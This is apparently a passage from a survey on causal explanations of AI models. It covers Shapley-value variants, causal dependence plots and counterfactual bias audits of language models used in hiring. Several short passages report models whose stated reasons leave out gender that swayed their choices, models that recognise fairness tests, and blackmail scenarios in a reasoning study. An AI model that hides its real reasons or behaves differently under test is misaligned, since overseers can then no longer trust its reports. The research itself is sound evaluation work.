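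They also compared the two methods on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors. They took a feature's correct contribution to be its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. The marginal values came closer to this target. But the target is a direct effect by definition, so the experiment could not have supported the view that an explanation should include indirect effects.

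Heskes and colleagues object that marginal Shapley values give no credit to root causes that work through other features, such as a genetic marker that affects a patient's symptoms. Their method, causal Shapley values, fills in the missing features according to a causal diagram, so setting a feature changes the features it affects but not the ones that cause it.

In the invented bank, take an applicant whose income is 2 units above average and whose savings are 3 units above average. The score is 3 points above average, and the methods divide these points differently:

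| Method | Income raises savings: credit to income | Income raises savings: credit to savings | Savings raise income: credit to income | Savings raise income: credit to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Causal | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |

Setting income to 2 raises expected savings by 1, so the method gives income one point if it considers income first and none if it considers savings first, for an average of 0.5. Only the causal method distinguishes between the two diagrams, and it relies on someone to supply the diagram.

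The main example from Heskes and colleagues is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. The marginal values explain both predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature. The causal values also credit the season. Heskes and colleagues consider this the more natural explanation because 13°C is cool for early October and warm for December. They cite psychological work on how people compare events with what is normal, but had not tested the explanations on users.

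*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. Some researchers welcome a method that can give credit to a feature the model ignores, while others consider such credit paradoxical. According to the paper, both sides' methods have drawbacks. Conditional methods need an additional model of how the features are related, and interventional methods feed the model combinations of features unlike those in its training data.

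A hypothesis-driven explanation can avoid much of this dispute, because the user can specify the comparison. "The model would approve me if I entered a higher income" is about a direct effect, which is usually also what a developer needs when looking for faults in the model. "The model would approve me if I earned more" is about a total effect. An association would help someone guess an applicant's score from their income, but it supports neither claim. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends interventional values for debugging and conditional ones for measuring predictive importance. It also endorses an earlier proposal that every paper should name the version it computes. Applicants are unlikely to know these names, so a tool would have to ask them in plain words whether the other features should stay the same.

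### Letting the consequences follow

In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) show how to plot both kinds of effect. The user supplies a causal model of the features. For each person in the data and each new value of the chosen feature, the software simulates what the person's other features would become, then runs the predictive model on the result.

The simulation preserves how each person differs from the prediction. The applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 3 has 2 units more in savings than income alone would predict (3 − 0.5 × 2). If the income rises to 4, the simulation keeps these 2 units and adds 0.5 × 4, so savings become 4. The score rises from 3 to 4.

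If the software instead resets all the consequences to their recorded values, the plot shows the direct effect. Loftus and colleagues prove that this plot is identical to a partial dependence plot. A flat partial dependence plot therefore rules out only an average direct effect, which isn't enough to conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

The two effects can have opposite signs. In one example from Loftus and colleagues, parents' income P influences school funding F, and both influence graduates' starting salary S. Leaving out random variation, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². Suppose a model has learned the salary equation exactly, and income rises from 0.5 to 1. If funding stays fixed, the predicted salary falls by 0.75. If funding responds to income, funding rises from 0.25 to 2 and the predicted salary rises by 1. Loftus and colleagues found a similar reversal in measurements of proteins in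 human cells. As the level of one protein (PKA) increased, the predicted level of another fell when the other inputs stayed fixed, but rose when they changed in response.

The method can also show the effect of something that isn't an input. A regulator such as Maya may find that a bank's model does not use gender, so there is no cell to edit. But if gender affects pay and pay affects savings, gender can still have a total effect on the score. Loftus and colleagues suggest that the regulator could supply the causal model for such an audit, since the bank may have no incentive to do so. The law may treat some routes from gender to the score as acceptable and others as discrimination, in which case the audit would have to measure them separately.

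Partial dependence plots have a second causal reading, about the world. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the plot's formula is the same as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate causal effects from observations. The plot can therefore estimate how changing a feature would affect real house prices or salaries, but only under demanding conditions. The model must predict well, the other features must block every confounding route, and none of them may be a consequence of the plotted feature.

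Their data on 398 car models show why the last condition matters. Japanese cars travel much further on a gallon than American ones. Origin comes before every other feature, so this comparison gives its total effect. When the other features are held fixed, the Japanese advantage becomes much smaller, because the American cars have engines more than twice as large on average. This smaller figure is close to a direct effect, but a buyer who wants to know which country's cars use less fuel needs the total effect.

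### Does every explanation need a causal model?

*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) gives the most ambitious answer to this dispute. Karimi and colleagues had earlier studied recourse, the changes a person can make to obtain a different decision. They argued that counterfactual explanations should account for how features influence one another, so that people can act on the explanations. In the invented bank, an applicant who needs one more point could be told to save one more unit. If income raises savings, earning two more units would also work, but a search that edits each cell separately would miss this option.

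The position paper extends the argument to explainable AI as a whole. Karimi sorts the field's questions into six kinds, covering the data, the model and individual decisions, and argues that answering all of them correctly requires the true causal model. The proof of this assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, because a wrong causal model must give at least one wrong answer. The proof doesn't show that any particular question requires the true causal model. For example, someone can find out what the AI model would do with a different number on the form without knowing how income affects savings.

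Karimi's practical advice is more moderate. Researchers can rarely obtain the true causal model, and how much causal knowledge they need depends on the explanation's purpose. Explanations based on correlations may be enough to spot a pattern or a possible bias, but someone planning to act needs at least an approximate causal model. Heskes and colleagues also consider a complete causal model "hardly realistic". Their method needs only a rough causal order, such as season before weather, and a judgement about whether related features in the same group influence each other or share a hidden cause. To estimate a single total effect, Loftus and colleagues need to know only what the chosen feature influences, directly or through other features.

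### How a wrong diagram changes the answer

Reversing an arrow in the causal graph can create an effect or make one disappear. If the graph shows income raising savings when savings actually raise income, the software will report that income has a total effect of 0.5 on the score instead of 0. An applicant may then take a second job to improve their score and gain nothing. The direction of some arrows is safe to assume, because a loan application cannot change the applicant's age, but the direction between the loan amount and its duration is much less certain.

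Some methods assign different credits when an arrow is added to the causal graph, even if the arrow carries no influence. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier way to include causal knowledge, are computed by considering causes before their consequences. Heskes and colleagues apply them to a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of 0.25. Adding the assumption that the first feature comes before the second, with no influence between them, changes the credits to 0 and 0.5 but leaves the ordinary causal Shapley values unchanged.

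An unmeasured confounder biases the estimated effect when the user works from records. In the earlier bank example, small loans had an approval rate 28 points higher than large ones, and 18 of those points came from age. If the bank had not recorded applicants' ages, no calculation could have removed those 18 points. When the outcome is a model's output, anything that affects it has to act through the model's inputs, so an analyst who has the complete list of inputs can check which ones the analysis left out. There is no such list of everything that affects whether people repay their loans.

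Adjusting for too many features is also a mistake. An analyst who wants the total effect of income but compares only people with equal savings will find 0, because income affects the output only through savings. Adjusting for a consequence can also make a feature appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a model approves everyone with a good repayment history and ignores the loan amount. Of 400 applicants, half want large loans and half have a poor history, and the two are unrelated. The bank keeps files only on applications that go to manual review, which happens if the loan is large or the history is poor.

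| Applications in the review files | Good history (approved) | Poor history (rejected) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loans | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Small loans | 0 | 100 | 0% |

In these files, asking for more money appears to raise the chance of approval by 50 points. Small loans reached review only when the applicant had a poor history, so the comparison is between applicants with different histories. Statisticians call a variable like "sent to review" a collider, because two arrows in a causal diagram point to it. Zhao and Hastie draw a diagram in which the same variable is both a confounder and a collider. Adjusting for it blocks one misleading path but opens another, so the analyst must also adjust for a further variable. Adjusting for every variable in the file can therefore introduce bias.

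### Inputs that no applicant would have

Measuring a direct effect doesn't require a causal diagram, but it can still involve inputs that never occur. Lakkaraju and colleagues doubled applicants' ages, which moves everyone older than half the maximum age outside the range of the data. If the oldest applicant were 76, every applicant over 38 would become older than anyone the model had learned from.

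How a model behaves outside the range of its training data depends largely on its type. A random forest divides ages at thresholds found in that data, so beyond the last threshold it treats a 100-year-old like a 76-year-old. A logistic regression continues the trend it found among younger people. These outputs describe the models but are not evidence of how the bank treats real older applicants. The problem is worse when a second statistical model estimates the effect, as in the credit tests, because that model must also extrapolate. The drop of 0.35 in the score may partly reflect this extrapolation. A better test would make applicants ten years older and leave out those whose new age does not occur in the data.

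Some edits also contradict the rest of the form. The German Credit data include the instalment as a percentage of disposable income. Halving the loan amount while keeping the same duration and interest rate would roughly halve that percentage. If Jack halves only the amount, he tests an application in which the smaller loan has the same monthly cost. To find out what would happen if he borrowed less, he has to change both cells. The link between them is arithmetic, so he can include it without a debatable causal assumption. Loftus and colleagues point out that a causal model can contain known formulas like this even when the other relationships are uncertain. They also note that it makes no sense to change only one of a country's population, GDP and GDP per person.

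When one feature is edited, also updating the features it causally affects usually makes the inputs more realistic, but it makes the result depend on the causal diagram. A simple edit, which leaves those other features unchanged, at least gives a correct answer to a narrower question.

### What data can and cannot test

Computing an effect from a diagram does not test the diagram. The software would compute a total effect of 0.5 from one diagram of income and savings and 0 from the other, and show no error in either case. A plausible result is also only weak evidence for the diagram, because people tend to draw diagrams that fit what they already believe.

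Some diagrams make predictions that data can contradict, mostly because of their missing arrows. If age influences income, income influences savings, and there is no other connection, then age should be unrelated to savings among people with the same income. With linear relationships, the correlation between age and savings should also equal the product of the other two correlations. If these are 0.4 and 0.5, it should be 0.2. A clearly higher figure, such as 0.35, would show that something is missing, perhaps a direct arrow from age to savings.

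| Diagram | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Age → income → savings | Age and savings are unrelated among people with the same income |
| Age → savings → income | Age and income are unrelated among people with the same savings |
| Age → income, age → savings | Income and savings are unrelated among people of the same age |
| Arrows between all three pairs | No such prediction |

A third feature can therefore help to show the direction of influence between income and savings when data on those two alone can't. This works here partly because nothing can change a person's age. Without that background knowledge, we couldn't rule out a diagram in which income influences both age and savings, since it makes the same prediction as the first diagram. Karimi notes that, even with unlimited data, methods for learning diagrams often produce a group of diagrams that fit equally well. These methods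 also usually assume that there are no hidden common causes and that opposing influences don't cancel out. With limited data, they can easily miss a weak relationship.

The last row of the table describes the loan diagram of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which data on its three variables cannot refute. Its arrows are a cautious choice, because an unnecessary arrow can turn out to have zero strength, while omitting a necessary one builds in a false assumption. But the diagram's most doubtful assumption is that no fourth variable, such as duration, confounds the comparison. Testing this requires including more of the recorded features.

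Anyone who can run the model can test the arrow from an input to the output by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes. Arrows between features in the real world are harder to test. For example, running a bank's model cannot show whether a pay rise increases savings. Finding that out takes an experiment or a study that follows people over time. Zhao and Hastie therefore treat their plots as a source of causal hypotheses that a more carefully designed study should check.

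### Rival diagrams and sensitivity analysis

When tests can't settle which of several diagrams is right, the user can compute the effect under each. Loftus and colleagues do this for the salary example by adding a second diagram in which parents' income has no influence on school funding. For the model that learned the salary equation exactly, raising income from 0.5 to 1 changes the predicted salary by +1 under the first diagram and −0.75 under the second. Whether higher parental income raises or lowers the predicted salary therefore depends on whether income influences school funding. In a breast cancer example, an algorithm that learned the diagram from data could not determine the direction of the arrow between cell size and cell shape, so Loftus and colleagues drew the plots for both directions.

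The resulting range covers only the diagrams that someone thought to include, and it is not a confidence interval. It can still settle some claims. In the income and savings example, the total effect is either 0 or 0.5, so "one more unit of income would raise my score by a full point" is false under every diagram considered, while "one more unit of income would raise my score a little" remains undecided. Karimi suggests letting users correct an approximate diagram as they go, which would make the diagram another hypothesis for them to test.

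Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the earlier bank example, small loans still had an approval rate 10 points higher than large loans after adjustment for age. Suppose an unrecorded characteristic raises the approval rate by b points for loans of either size, and within each age group the share of people who have it is higher by d among those who ask for small loans. It then adds b × d points to the apparent effect. To account for all 10 points, a characteristic that raises the rate by 20 points would have to be present in, say, 70% of those who ask for small loans and 20% of those who ask for large ones. A characteristic that raises the rate by 5 points could account for at most 5 of the 10, even if everyone who asked for a small loan had it and nobody else did.

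The calculation cannot show whether such a characteristic exists, but it gives someone who doubts the result a specific claim to defend, and the bank something to look for in its records.

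## How can hypotheses about a language model be tested?

A recruiter who asks a language model which candidates to interview may wonder whether a candidate's gender changes the advice. With a credit model, a user can edit one column and run the model again, but a CV has no gender column. Gender may show in the first name, the pronouns in a reference, or the captaincy of a women's football team. To test the hypothesis, someone has to rewrite the text so that only the gender changes. Researchers use the term "concept" for a property like this, which is expressed in the words of a text instead of in a single cell.

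### From a question to a number

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 13 models the recruiter's question. They borrowed the method from labour economists, who send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

1. Define the concept. Gao and colleagues let the candidate's name stand for gender.
2. Produce paired texts. For about 6,000 real job advertisements, they built 48,048 pairs of profiles with the same education and work history, one with a man's name and one with a woman's.
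3. Run the model on both versions. They asked for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its likeliest word every time. At higher settings the answers vary, so the tester has to run each version many times and record the share of yeses.
4. Average the difference between the two versions.
5. State the uncertainty.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, the two answers differed in 2,577 pairs. The model chose only the man in 1,750 of them and only the woman in 827. The gap is (1,750 − 827) / 48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.71 to 2.13.

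A smaller, invented test shows why the number of pairs matters. A recruiter tries 200 pairs of CVs:

| The model's advice | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Interview both | 90 |
| Interview neither | 80 |
| Interview only the woman | 20 |
| Interview only the man | 10 |

The model recommends 110 of the women and 100 of the men, a gap of 5 percentage points in favour of women. The standard error is √(20 + 10 − 10²/200) / 200, or about 2.7 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.3 to +10.3, so the recruiter can't rule out that gender makes no difference. With 800 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would run from +2.3 to +7.7. Running the same 200 pairs fifty times each would remove the randomness in the model's answers but would not add new CVs.

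The answer to the recruiter's question depends on the model. Of the 13 models, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men. Ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. An average can also hide large effects in a few cases. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which compared nearly a million machine-written summaries of CVs under different names, reports rare but consequential effects that a smaller study could miss.

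The first step deserves more thought than it usually gets. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) changed gender in several ways: swapping pronouns, turning "Neil" into "Neila", and adding explicit labels such as "male Director". Each version tests a slightly different hypothesis, and a model may react to one but not another. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found that six models also preferred some names to others according to the age, race and popularity they suggest. Replacing "Jayden" with "Gertrude", for example, changes a candidate's apparent age by half a century as well as their apparent gender.

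### When a rewrite changes more than the concept

Gao and colleagues changed only the names in profiles with a fixed layout. Real CVs are messier, and testers often ask another language model to rewrite them, which can introduce further changes.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how unintended edits in rewritten texts distort experiments on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typing errors when it rewrote a text, even with instructions to change nothing else. For one experiment, they chose a concept that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that start with one.

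One such review started with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the second text to start with a vowel again. This third text had no typing errors and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two machine-written texts gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the estimate from a single rewrite became more misleading as typing errors increased, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero.

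The correction only works if the side effects are the same in both directions. If the rewriting model makes women sound warmer and men more ambitious, a second rewrite will not cancel the difference. The correction also assumes that the side effects add to the score independently of the concept's value. A tester should therefore read a sample of the pairs, because no formula can verify that a rewrite did not change a candidate's achievements.

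Even an edit that changes only the intended detail can mislead, because language models react to small changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text, because longer edits change more answers. They used this comparison to re-examine a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, none of them for gender. To check that their method could detect a real effect, they swapped genders again and asked "Is this patient male?" The two models they tested changed 87% and 96% of their answers.

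The recruiter needs to know the direction of the changes as well as their number. In the invented test, changing the gender altered the advice in 30 of 200 pairs. Suppose paraphrasing alters it in 28, half of them in each direction. The two rates are almost the same, but paraphrasing gives no one an advantage, while changing the gender moves the advice 5 points towards women. Yang and colleagues saw this pattern when a model had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person in the biography from a man to a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, yet it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Similarly, general sensitivity to wording would not explain why GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the man about twice as often as only the woman.

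In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, treated applicants differently by demographic group. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic group.

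They took unusual care to check how small a disparity their test could detect. When they added an artificial disparity of 0.50 to the rankings, the test recovered 0.48, but it could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. One of their checks first seemed to show that Black applicants scored 0.32 points lower when the instructions were reworded. The gap fell to 0.01 once they accounted for the two groups having received different applications. This difference had confounded the comparison, even though the experiment was designed to prevent confounding.

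They also warn that a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in normal use, which is harder to act on. When they asked the models what an obvious side-by-side comparison was for, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. When they disguised the purpose by varying the quality of the applications, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias.

### How the method developed

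*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the causal concept effect for models that classify images. It is the average treatment effect of a concept's presence on the model's output.

The causal concept effect measures how much a model's output changes when one concept in the input changes and everything else stays the same. Goyal and colleagues illustrated the need for this measure with a model trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in pictures. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green, but the model learned to ignore colour. When they changed only the colour of each bar, the output stayed the same, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an explanation method based on correlation, still gave colour its maximum score of 1.0.

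Changing a concept in a photograph or a paragraph is much harder than repainting a bar. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), paid workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews by hand, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise) to make it positive, negative or absent. This produced 15,089 texts. Five other workers judged each aspect, and five rated each whole review from one to five stars. The majority judgement matched the intended edit 99% of the time.

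The collection makes it possible to compare a concept's effect on people's ratings with its effect on a model's. The figures below are for BERT, a small language model trained to predict the stars:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in people's ratings | Change in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
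| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned. That is fair for food and noise, but service changes the model's rating by almost half a star too much.

Their main purpose was to test explanation methods, which have to estimate these effects without seeing the edited reviews. A crude baseline did best overall, and most of the more sophisticated methods could not beat it. To estimate how better service would change the model's rating of a review, the baseline looked for a different review with good service and otherwise similar aspects, and compared the model's outputs for the two.

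Human editors are expensive, and they can only guess what a reviewer would have written if the meal had been better. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the causal rules of an artificial setting. In its CV data, gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence the candidate's quality. To change a candidate's gender, the software works out what else would change, keeps the same persona and outline, and has GPT-4o write a new personal statement. The reference answer is therefore the total effect of gender, including its effects through education and work experience, not the direct effect of changing a name.

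The new benchmark reversed an earlier result from CEBaB, where explanations based on edits by a language model had beaten methods that search for a similar existing text. On LIBERTy, the best search method correctly ordered the effects of two changes 74% of the time, while the explanations based on edits did so 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB rewards edits that resemble a human editor's, which language models are good at producing. This explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to distrust high scores from a single benchmark.

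They also measured how much a candidate's gender affects each model's judgement of a CV. GPT-4o scored 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the true effect in the invented world. They attribute GPT-4o's low sensitivity to training that discourages bias, but they did not compare the model before and after such training. Changing the gender also changed the candidate's education and experience, so the 0.21 does not measure discrimination.

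### Do the model's stated reasons match?

Asking the model whether gender influenced its advice would take much less work than building pairs of CVs, but a model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations mentioned skills, traits and age. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, 30% of the time. In 100 runs of each version, no explanation mentioned gender.

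To measure how faithfully a language model explains its answers, Matton and colleagues use a second model to list the concepts in a question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. For each concept, they calculate its causal effect, which is how much the distribution of answers shifts, and how often the model's explanations give the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so it is high when the concepts that most affect the answers are also the ones the model mentions most.

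They ran each version 50 times and pooled information across questions to steady the estimates:

| Model | Faithfulness on social bias questions | Faithfulness on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, but the ranking is very uncertain because each set had only 30 questions and the models' uncertainty ranges overlap widely (on the first set, 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o).

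Explanations can also score high despite a serious omission. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, mainly because its explanations mentioned the men's tasks, which did influence its answer. The men's wealth had nearly as large an effect, but the explanations almost never mentioned it. For a recruiter worried about gender, the two numbers for gender are more useful than the overall score.

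A model's stated reasons can still help predict its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a related question. This held for every model in the study. The two findings are compatible because an explanation that mentions age and skills may improve most predictions while leaving out the role of gender.

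*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit a language model's explanations of its own answers. The model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change how well the model performs, so the recruiter should include a request for reasons in the test only if the model will be used with one.

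Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester can edit this reasoning to see whether a particular sentence matters. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Replacing a sentence with a handwritten one had almost no effect on the decision, but some replacements generated by the model itself eliminated the behaviour altogether. The handwritten sentences often fitted the context badly, and the model ignored them or soon wrote over them, so a hypothesis can fail a test because the edit was clumsy.

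### Testing what happens inside the model

A hypothesis can also concern the model's internal workings, for example that a certain group of units represents the candidate's gender and that the advice depends on this representation. To test this, the tester has to change the activity of those units and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Finding units whose activity differs between men's and women's CVs is not enough, because a model may represent a candidate's gender without using it.

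Arithmetic gives the clearest example. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and someone claims that one component holds the sum of the first two. The tester runs the model on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 5 + 1 + 7. In a third run, on 2 + 3 + 4 again, the tester overwrites the component's activity with a copy from the second run. Rival hypotheses predict different outputs:

| What the component holds | Output after the replacement |
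|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Only the first number | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| The total of all three | 13 |
| Nothing the model uses | 9 |

This kind of replacement is the basic experiment of causal abstraction, an approach that Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. Researchers write the hypothesis as a simple program and check whether each step corresponds to a part of the network.

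Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by making changes inside the model that should not affect its output if the hypothesis is correct. Suppose the model is adding 2 + 3 + 4, and the hypothesis is that one component holds only the sum of the first two numbers. The tester can replace that component's activity with its activity from 1 + 4 + 8, and the output should still be 9 because 1 + 4 equals 2 + 3. The method makes such replacements throughout the network. It also replaces the activity of every part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activity from random inputs. The tester then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

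Passing a test supports the hypothesis for the inputs tested. It doesn't rule out another hypothesis that predicts the same outputs, or a different mechanism for larger numbers. A failure is also ambiguous, because an output of 9 in the first experiment could mean that the component does nothing or that another part of the network holds a copy of the sum. Abraham and colleagues add that such interventions can put a network into states that never normally occur. Comparing the results with a control also helps. Yang and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues, who found that common methods for interpreting a network can produce plausible explanations even when its weights are random.

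*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) altered the internal activity of models making hiring decisions. Several models treated candidates differently by race and gender once the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The gaps in interview rates were as large as 12%. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that correlated with race and gender, and neutralized them while the model was running. The gaps then fell below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%, while the models otherwise performed about as well as before. This is good evidence that the biased decisions depended on those patterns, since an edit that merely damaged the model would have hurt its general performance, but the patterns may also represent things other than race and gender.

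The same check can test an explanation method. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) trains a module to make small edits to a model's internal activity and scores the importance of each edit. It then removes one edit at a time, reruns the later layers, and compares the change in output with that edit's score.

### Agents that run the tests

All these procedures take many small experiments, and an AI agent can carry out most of them. MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024, investigates what parts of an image model respond to. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of it to name visual concepts. The agent first looks at the real images that activate a unit most strongly. It then writes code to generate new images or edit existing ones, measures the unit's response and revises its hypothesis. If the top images all show dogs on grass, for example,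 the agent could remove the dogs, then the grass, and see which change stops the unit from responding. The agent stops when it is confident or after 25 rounds, and returns a description and a short label.

A successor called SAIA, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse results from earlier ones. It also has tools that summarize what a set of images has in common and describe the regions that activate a unit.

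These agents choose the hypothesis, the experiments and when to stop, so they can settle on a label after trying only images that fit it. HYVE is partly protected against this because, unlike the others, it writes down its prediction before each test. Users of the other agents can ask for images that should not activate the unit and check that they don't.

For the recruiter's question, the closest tool is the pipeline that Arcuschin and colleagues built to find influences that a model does not mention in its reasoning. It works as follows:

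1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes concepts that might affect the decision.
2. It writes instructions for adding and removing each concept and produces the paired texts.
3. Another model rejects concepts whose edits change too much else.
4. The model under study decides on both versions, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. The pipeline drops hopeless concepts early, and it demands stronger evidence the more concepts it tests.
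5. The pipeline reports a concept if it has a significant effect and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In hiring, it found unmentioned gender effects in five of seven models. All of them favoured women, and most were between 3 and 5 points. It also found an effect the researchers had not looked for, in which QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking applicants by 4 points although the job description did not ask for languages.

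Arcuschin and colleagues tested the pipeline's accuracy by planting biases in a model through its instructions. They instructed the model to hide the bias in 40 cases and to state it openly in another 40. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones, for an accuracy of 92.5%. Every case contained a bias, so this figure does not measure how often the pipeline would raise a false alarm about an unbiased model. The strict statistical threshold limits false alarms due to chance, but not those due to faulty edits.

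Users should therefore check the edits first. The pipeline's quality filter rejected 42% of the proposed concepts, and its ratings were within one point of human ratings in 80% of cases, so some bad pairs will get through. In one published example, the software gave a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. A model might respond to that unusual combination rather than to the religion itself.

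The judgement about stated reasons also needs checking. The model that decides whether a concept was cited agreed with people 84% of the time, and it sometimes counts a passing mention as a reason. This happened most with Grok 4.1 Fast, which often mentioned an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant. The pipeline then dropped the concept, so it could fail to report a real influence.

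The pipeline can only test concepts that someone proposes, though users can add their own. Users must also judge for themselves whether an influence is unfair, because requiring fluent English may be legitimate for one job and a pretext for discrimination in another. All the pipeline's hiring tests used the same job description, for a software engineer. A recruiter hiring nurses would have to rerun them with nursing jobs, because the model's preference might be weaker or reversed.

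## Do people decide better when they weigh hypotheses instead of recommendations?

Sometimes they do, mainly when the AI is often wrong. Miller argued that people would decide better with evidence for and against each option than with a recommendation. Since 2024, several teams have tested this on house prices, incomes, suspicious ships, word puzzles and illegal posts. Two experiments found a benefit, one had mixed results, and two found no gain in accuracy.

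All these experiments test hypotheses about the world, such as where a ship is heading, rather than about a model. So they provide little evidence about whether Jack or Maya would learn more about the bank's model by testing their own claims.

### Hiding the answer and showing the evidence

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online and asked each of them to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house. The recommendation group also saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it, meaning how strongly each feature counted for or against that price. The explanation-only group saw the same weights but not the prediction, so they weren't told which price the weights referred to. The hypothesis-driven group could look at the weights for all three prices but saw no prediction.

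Over-reliance here is the share of the model's wrong predictions that a participant's answers matched, and under-reliance is the share of its correct predictions that they did not match. Two of the groups never saw a prediction, so for them these figures measure agreement with the model more than reliance on it.

Participants also divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. These points give a Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence, so lower scores are better. If someone is 70% sure of an answer, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong.

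| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Total time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

In this experiment, hiding the prediction cut over-reliance by 20 points but raised under-reliance by 23. People agreed with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions did not improve. Adding the evidence for the other two prices lowered under-reliance by 17 points, left over-reliance almost unchanged, and improved people's decisions.

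The table also shows how well people could tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. The recommendation group agreed with 82% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, a gap of 8 points. The gap was 5 points in the explanation-only group and 22 in the hypothesis-driven group. That 22-point gap is the best result for evaluative AI in any of the experiments. But no group saw the prediction together with the evidence for all three prices, so people might have done just as well with both.

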